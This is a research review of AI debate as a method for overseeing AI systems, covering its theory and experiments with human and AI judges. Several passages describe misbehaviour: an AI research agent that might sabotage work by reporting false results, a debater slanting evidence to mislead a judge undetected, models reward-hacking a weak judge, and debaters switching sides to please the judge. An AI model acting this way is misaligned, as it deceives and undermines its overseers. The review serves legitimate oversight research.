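Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, never has to locate a flaw and only gives probabilities. The game goes as follows:

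1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including for how they go together.
4. If these imply a different probability for the current claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains the difference on average, provided she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses it.
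5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and play returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice's gains are Bob's losses, and the stakes rise each round.

Suppose Alice's argument needs ten sub-claims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance, and these estimates are consistent. If Alice bets that one of his 90% estimates is too low, she gains 10 points nine times in ten and loses 90 points otherwise, so on average she gains nothing. In the older form of debate, Bob loses when neither side can find the flaw, but in this one Alice loses.

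The guarantee has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds and ρ (rho) a measure of how fragile the argument may be. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to her own sub-claims and argues in a way that isn't too fragile, she earns at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

on average, whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob keeps her average earnings to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

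where η (eta) is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Lying therefore earns her almost nothing.

Bob's computing needs grow only moderately with Alice's, but they contain a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. That factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to keep the number of sub-claims small. The protection against lies holds only on average across questions and assumes that Bob can adapt his strategy to Alice's.

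### The stability condition

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on the argument being stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is whatever most studies find. To overturn it, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones (1/6 ÷ 2/3). Even if the errors fall in the worst possible way, the conclusion is at most four times as likely to be wrong as a single study, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100.

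This definition does not require the errors to be independent. If there is a 1% chance that one fraudster faked every study, the conclusion is wrong 1% of the time, well within the 4% limit. Independent errors would make the majority far more reliable than that.

An earlier version of the definition used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision fixes this and adds as authors the three people who found the error.

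Alice loses if her honest argument is unstable, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a dishonest argument with the same structure. The researchers consider this the safer error. Since each step in a mathematical proof depends on earlier ones, they suggest that computers could check proofs, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Claims supported by convergent evidence, like those in geology, are natural candidates for debate.

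### Checking at random

In the 2026 successor by Li and colleagues, Bob no longer estimates probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, favoring those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues there.

If Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers support her when most do not, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim. If she claims that only 50 of 99 papers support her, her argument is nearly as brittle as a chain, because a single error could change the result and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the rules, she loses for making so fragile a claim.

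Bob catches a lie over d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, and 200 repetitions would catch the lie about 96% of the time. Unlike the estimator version's guarantee, this one applies to every question, not just on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses people only as a source of verdicts can do much better. In any such protocol, Bob and the judge together need a number of human judgments that grows like ρᵈ. A cleverer protocol of this kind therefore won't help an honest debater who has only fragile arguments.

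An early attempt to train models this way went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a very small, one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, and they argue that the models' size isn't the only reason. But such small models are poor evidence about strong ones, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator only to be well calibrated, whereas in the theory it plays directly against the prover.

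### What people still have to judge correctly

All these protocols end with human verdicts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, spell out what those verdicts have to be like. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It makes four claims:

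1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. Playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Continued training keeps the agent that way while it is in use.
4. The few remaining errors cannot cause a disaster.

The second claim depends on human judgment. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over many debates, but they need a limit on systematic ones, such as a tendency to accept claims that appeal to the judge's emotions. Debaters influence which claims the judge sees, so if the judge errs on a recognisable 5% of claims, a liar can steer every debate towards them, which the liar could not do if the same proportion of errors were random.

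AI models would imitate the human judges during most of the training, so the systematic errors in that imitation must also be limited. Trial debates in mathematics could measure how often judges are wrong, but the results might not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answer. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They suggest better tools for judges and rules that let debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge.

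They also admit that people may be able to learn some truths only from experience with many examples, and that a false argument may succeed by using one word in different senses in different sub-claims. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines.

### A correct verdict with a slant

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a slanted picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. The debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance is to blame, so it chooses evidence that hints at this. Unlike ordinary selective disclosure, this tactic doesn't aim to change the verdict, which is right, and the opponent has nothing false to refute.

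Their mathematical model is narrower than the example. It uses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each step. She first estimates the probability honestly, then shifts it slightly up or down, always in the same direction, depending on a hidden hypothesis. Holland and colleagues prove that if each shift is small enough, an honest Bob won't catch it and her chance of winning hardly changes. Yet the information the debate reveals about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to

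Δ² × T

where Δ (delta) is the size of the shift and T the number of steps, until it approaches the most there is to reveal. A shift half as large needs four times as many steps.

The theorem covers shifts of at most about 0.04 percentage points, which could take millions of steps to reveal much. The result also measures how much the debate reveals about the hidden hypothesis, not whether the judge comes to believe something false. It supports the worry about the bridge but doesn't prove that such framing would work on a person.

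The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge a pattern as well as a single figure, by asking the judge to average Alice's deviations over the last W steps. Honest errors tend to cancel in the average while a constant slant does not, so the smallest slant Bob can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. For slants above that size, Alice wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The judge has to do more checking. The remedy also assumes the slant keeps one direction, and Alice might escape it by alternating her shifts so that they average to zero.

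Geologists describing the end of the Cretaceous face a similar choice, since a true account can emphasize the asteroid or the volcanic eruptions. But other researchers can publish a different account, whereas a debate ends when the judge rules.

### Whether judges converge on the truth

A reader raises a more sweeping objection in a comment on Barnes and Christiano's report. The reader argues that the disputes people care about most are clashes between worldviews, in which each wrong belief protects the others. Two people with different worldviews will never agree on whether each step of a proof is valid, so in the reader's view, comparing their arguments step by step can't settle the dispute.

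A debater needs to persuade the judge, not the opponent, but this only partly solves the problem because judges have worldviews too. Buhl and colleagues avoid part of the problem by restricting their case to questions about AI research and excluding value judgments.

A better reply is that geologists once disagreed about whether continents could move at all, and came to agree as different kinds of evidence accumulated. Someone determined to resist independent traces needs a separate excuse for each. If each excuse has one chance in three of being true, the chance that all ten excuses for ten traces are true is one in 59,049. Agreement may still be partial, as it is among geologists who accept the asteroid impact but argue about the Deccan Traps.

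This reply fails when a single belief can explain away all the evidence. A judge who is convinced that the archive is full of forgeries can dismiss any number of documents the honest debater finds there for that same reason.

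## Experiments with judges who see only part of the evidence

Many debate experiments avoid the problem of forged documents by giving the judge some evidence that neither debater can fake. In most of them, one debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, so the judge's accuracy is also the honest debater's win rate. An accuracy of 50% would mean honesty has no advantage. But some judges score above 50% before they hear any debate, so each result also needs to be compared with the judge's accuracy without one.

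### Pixels and quotations

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018 with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six randomly picked pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

In later experiments, both debaters read a long story that the judge had not seen, then argued about a question with two possible answers. They could say anything, but software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Verified quotations are the closest thing to traces in these experiments, because they are checkable facts that the debaters can show or withhold. But a quotation is part of the story, whereas iridium is an effect of the asteroid impact, so the experiments test selective disclosure more directly than they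 test inference from effects to causes.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although they saw less of the story in debates (3.5%, against 5.8% in consultancies). The higher accuracy therefore didn't come from seeing more evidence. The researchers suggest that the opponent's failure to refute a claim made up for the missing quotations.

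When GPT-4 replaced the students, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, too close to tell apart. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the students did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from AI debaters. They used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judges' accuracy was:

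| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Making debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy, whereas making a lone adviser more persuasive reduced it. These results call for caution because developers had trained all these models to be honest, which may have made them poor liars.

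Khan and colleagues also read every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Often it left out a sentence from the story that clearly supported the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said. In 26% of the debates, quotations could not easily show the right answer.

### Taking the quotations away

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running three versions of a debate with an AI judge, in which the debaters could only argue, only quote, or do both. The judge was least accurate when they could only argue, because the dishonest debater could lie more easily, and most accurate when they could only quote. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

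Human judges also seem to have depended on the quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on them. Some AI judges, however, gave weight to unverified quotations even after being told to ignore them. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without such evidence, they say, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right.

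*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested the opposite change, letting the judge read everything, on three sets of questions about articles. Debate helped all the judges who hadn't seen the article except the weakest. But every judge did best when it read the article and answered the question itself. Judges given the article did not hear a debate, so the result doesn't show whether one would have helped them further. On mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters had no hidden article to quote, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The paper also cites two 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and others, in which debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

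### When a few checks are worse than none

Most judges outside the laboratory will be able to check some claims but not all. A small experiment tested this case. The researcher had an AI model write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, then prepared 106 questions that each required several facts about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the description, debated each question three times. The judge, either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate.

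The judge could also check a limited number of statements with an oracle. The oracle was another copy of the larger model, which had the description and answered "yes" if it supported the statement, "no" if it contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The dishonest debater won this share of the debates:

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
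| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. A judge that weighed evidence perfectly would not have, since it could ignore any uninformative answer. To explain the drop, the researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the oracle had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, one judge asked whether the description said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". Instead it answered "no", which made the honest debater seem to be lying.

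The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of its cases, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the oracle's "yes" as support for that debater's whole case. Such a statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, however certain the judge is that it is true. Holland and colleagues cite other recent work in which language models used evidence to manipulate beliefs without stating anything directly false.

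The larger judge could have coped with a faulty oracle by weighing the oracle's answer against its own prior confidence. It was right about 98% of the time without checks, which is odds of 49 to 1. Suppose the oracle answers "no" to 10% of an honest debater's statements and 50% of a dishonest one's. One "no" then divides the odds that a debater is honest by 5. If the judge favoured that debater beforehand, the odds fall only to 49 to 5, or about 91%, so it should keep its verdict. The judges that changed their verdicts gave one bad check too much weight.

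The result for 20 checks is weaker than it looks, because it comes from only 39 debates. If the dishonest debater's true win rate were still 1.9%, the debater would have a 47% chance of winning none of them.

The larger judge's success without any checks is surprising, since it could confirm no more than the judge of the unrevealed coin. The researcher's published sample debate suggests an explanation. The debaters disagreed about whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy. The honest debater said that the country's iron output had surpassed its earlier bronze output, and the dishonest one called this "misleading" but did not deny it. The judge could rely on the fact because both sides accepted it, but a debater that cared only about winning might have denied it.

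### Finding evidence or checking it

Debate could help a judge by supplying evidence from a text the judge has not read, or by making the judge better at checking evidence it already has. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, isolates the second effect by hiding nothing from the judge. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defends it. A critic, which is a copy of that model, says whether it agrees. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is right. The comparison condition has no critic.

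The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. They scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

The judges in the three successful pairs improved mostly at rejecting wrong solutions. A critic could name an input on which the program would fail, or an example in the puzzle that did not fit the proposed rule. The judge could see the whole problem and confirm such an objection, but it needed the critic to point out the flaw. Debate can therefore help even when no evidence is hidden from the judge.

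In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges did its own checking in 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 31% with one. Because the two differences always occurred together, five pairs are too few to show which matters more.

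Further argument rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect from cutting debates from three turns to one, and Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds didn't help AI judges. These results fit poorly with the theory, in which the exchange gradually narrows a large dispute to one small fact, but none of the experiments required the debaters to narrow their dispute.

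All these debaters were models following instructions, and none had trained by debating in front of the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment that included such training. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was trained to solve mathematics problems, with the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. Without an opposing critic, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance fell. When a critic was included, the judge remained reliable throughout training, and the method closed 45% of the performance gap between a weak baseline and a strong one.

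The paper also warns that, without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell when a judge had been fooled. Nobody could check a judgment about a hidden fact in this way.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer at the start, but many real judges do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim, questioned either two debaters or a single adviser over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, working from reference sources it could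 cite.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Among the sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was small enough to be chance. Consultancy was most dangerous for people who were already right. When the adviser argued for the false answer, only 49% of them kept their correct view.

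The experiment shows the value of an opponent more clearly than the value of checkable evidence. Both the debaters and the lone adviser could cite sources, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the citations contributed.

In the October 2026 experiments described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters argued about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had no private source to quote from. The researchers chose pairs of statements so that about half the judges would start with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed.

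Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined verdicts by voting within small groups and gave confident judges more weight.

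AI judges varied much more. These figures are for four that started with no instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew the relevant facts from their training, so debate could add little.

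The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs. When Claude Sonnet 4 started with false beliefs, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. With true beliefs, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The judge had both sides' arguments each time, and it moved toward its assigned beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more open to correction. When it started with false beliefs, its accuracy rose from 3.5%, but only to 20.2%.

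### Arguing for something the debater does not believe

Even if the judge can check nothing, honesty might have an advantage because lying is difficult in itself. Several members of the same team tested this a year earlier. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four models debate 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked each model for its view several times, in different words, and dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

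All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. However, when another model compared single arguments outside the debates, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's opinions may explain both results. In debates where the two sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shared most of the debaters' beliefs, the side they believed would usually win, even with worse arguments. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's beliefs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the results came from those beliefs or from a real difficulty in lying.

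Before some debates, a model read a description of a judge who disagreed with it and could then choose which side to argue. The models often switched to the judge's side. This resembles the instrumental policy that Christiano worried about, in which a model gives whatever answer it expects to please.

### Where the results conflict

The largest disagreement is over whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found clear gains in three pairs of models. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a judge who simply answered the question, while the 2026 experiment mainly compared it with a judge who had heard only from the proposer. The 2026 experiment also used newer models and let the critic agree with a correct solution, so neither model had to defend something it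 thought was false. Any of these differences could help explain the conflicting results.

Consultancy can be an easy baseline to beat, because if an experimenter makes the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who trusts the adviser will do no better than chance. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own results.

The results also differ on whether the honest side's advantage grows as debaters become more skilled. Khan and colleagues found that it did. Kenton and colleagues found a slight trend in that direction on questions about articles the judge could not see, and no clear trend on other questions. They suggest that skill matters more when the judge depends on the debaters for information. This is usually the case in a dispute about a past event, so the results on hidden articles are probably the better guide there.

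Results for AI judges with assigned beliefs also differed between studies. In the COVID-19 study, they reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for human judges, but in the October 2026 experiments they ended up close to the human level. The researchers think the difference may depend on how strongly the assigned beliefs override what a model learned in training.

Carro and colleagues found that their judge strongly favoured whoever spoke second, while Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect of speaking order. The difference may be due to the questions. A judge of a moral dilemma has no factual answer to rely on, so the last argument, which goes unanswered, may have more influence.

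### What the experiments have not varied

Researchers have varied the evidence itself much less than the debaters' skill, the judge's opinions, the presence of an opponent and the judge's ability to check claims. The digit test compared four pixels with six, but none of the later experiments controlled how many separate pieces of evidence supported each answer. Extra rounds let debaters quote more of a story but don't change its contents. The experiment with fictional worlds varied how many statements the judge could check but kept the facts the same.

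None of these experiments varied whether the pieces of evidence were independent. A story is a single source and is nearly always right about its own plot, so a judge has little reason to ask whether two quotations from it share an error. A direct test could give debaters five reports of an invented event. In one version, five witnesses would write separately, and in the other, four would copy the first. If debate works as hoped, the judge should be much less confident in the reports in the second version, because the opponent would point out the copying.

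The October 2026 experiments varied how independent the judges were. Increasing a panel from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven did not reliably improve its verdicts, presumably because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. When the panel contained different models, discussion among seven judges raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The experiments have also kept other conditions fixed. The right answer was always among the judge's options, except in the moral debates, which had no right answer. Both debaters had the same information, so no honest debater faced an opponent with documents it had never seen. The hidden stories were complete, whereas most of what happened in the past has left no record. Evidence was either impossible to forge or, when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, completely unverified, so no experiment tested a judge who knew that, for example,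 one document in ten was forged.
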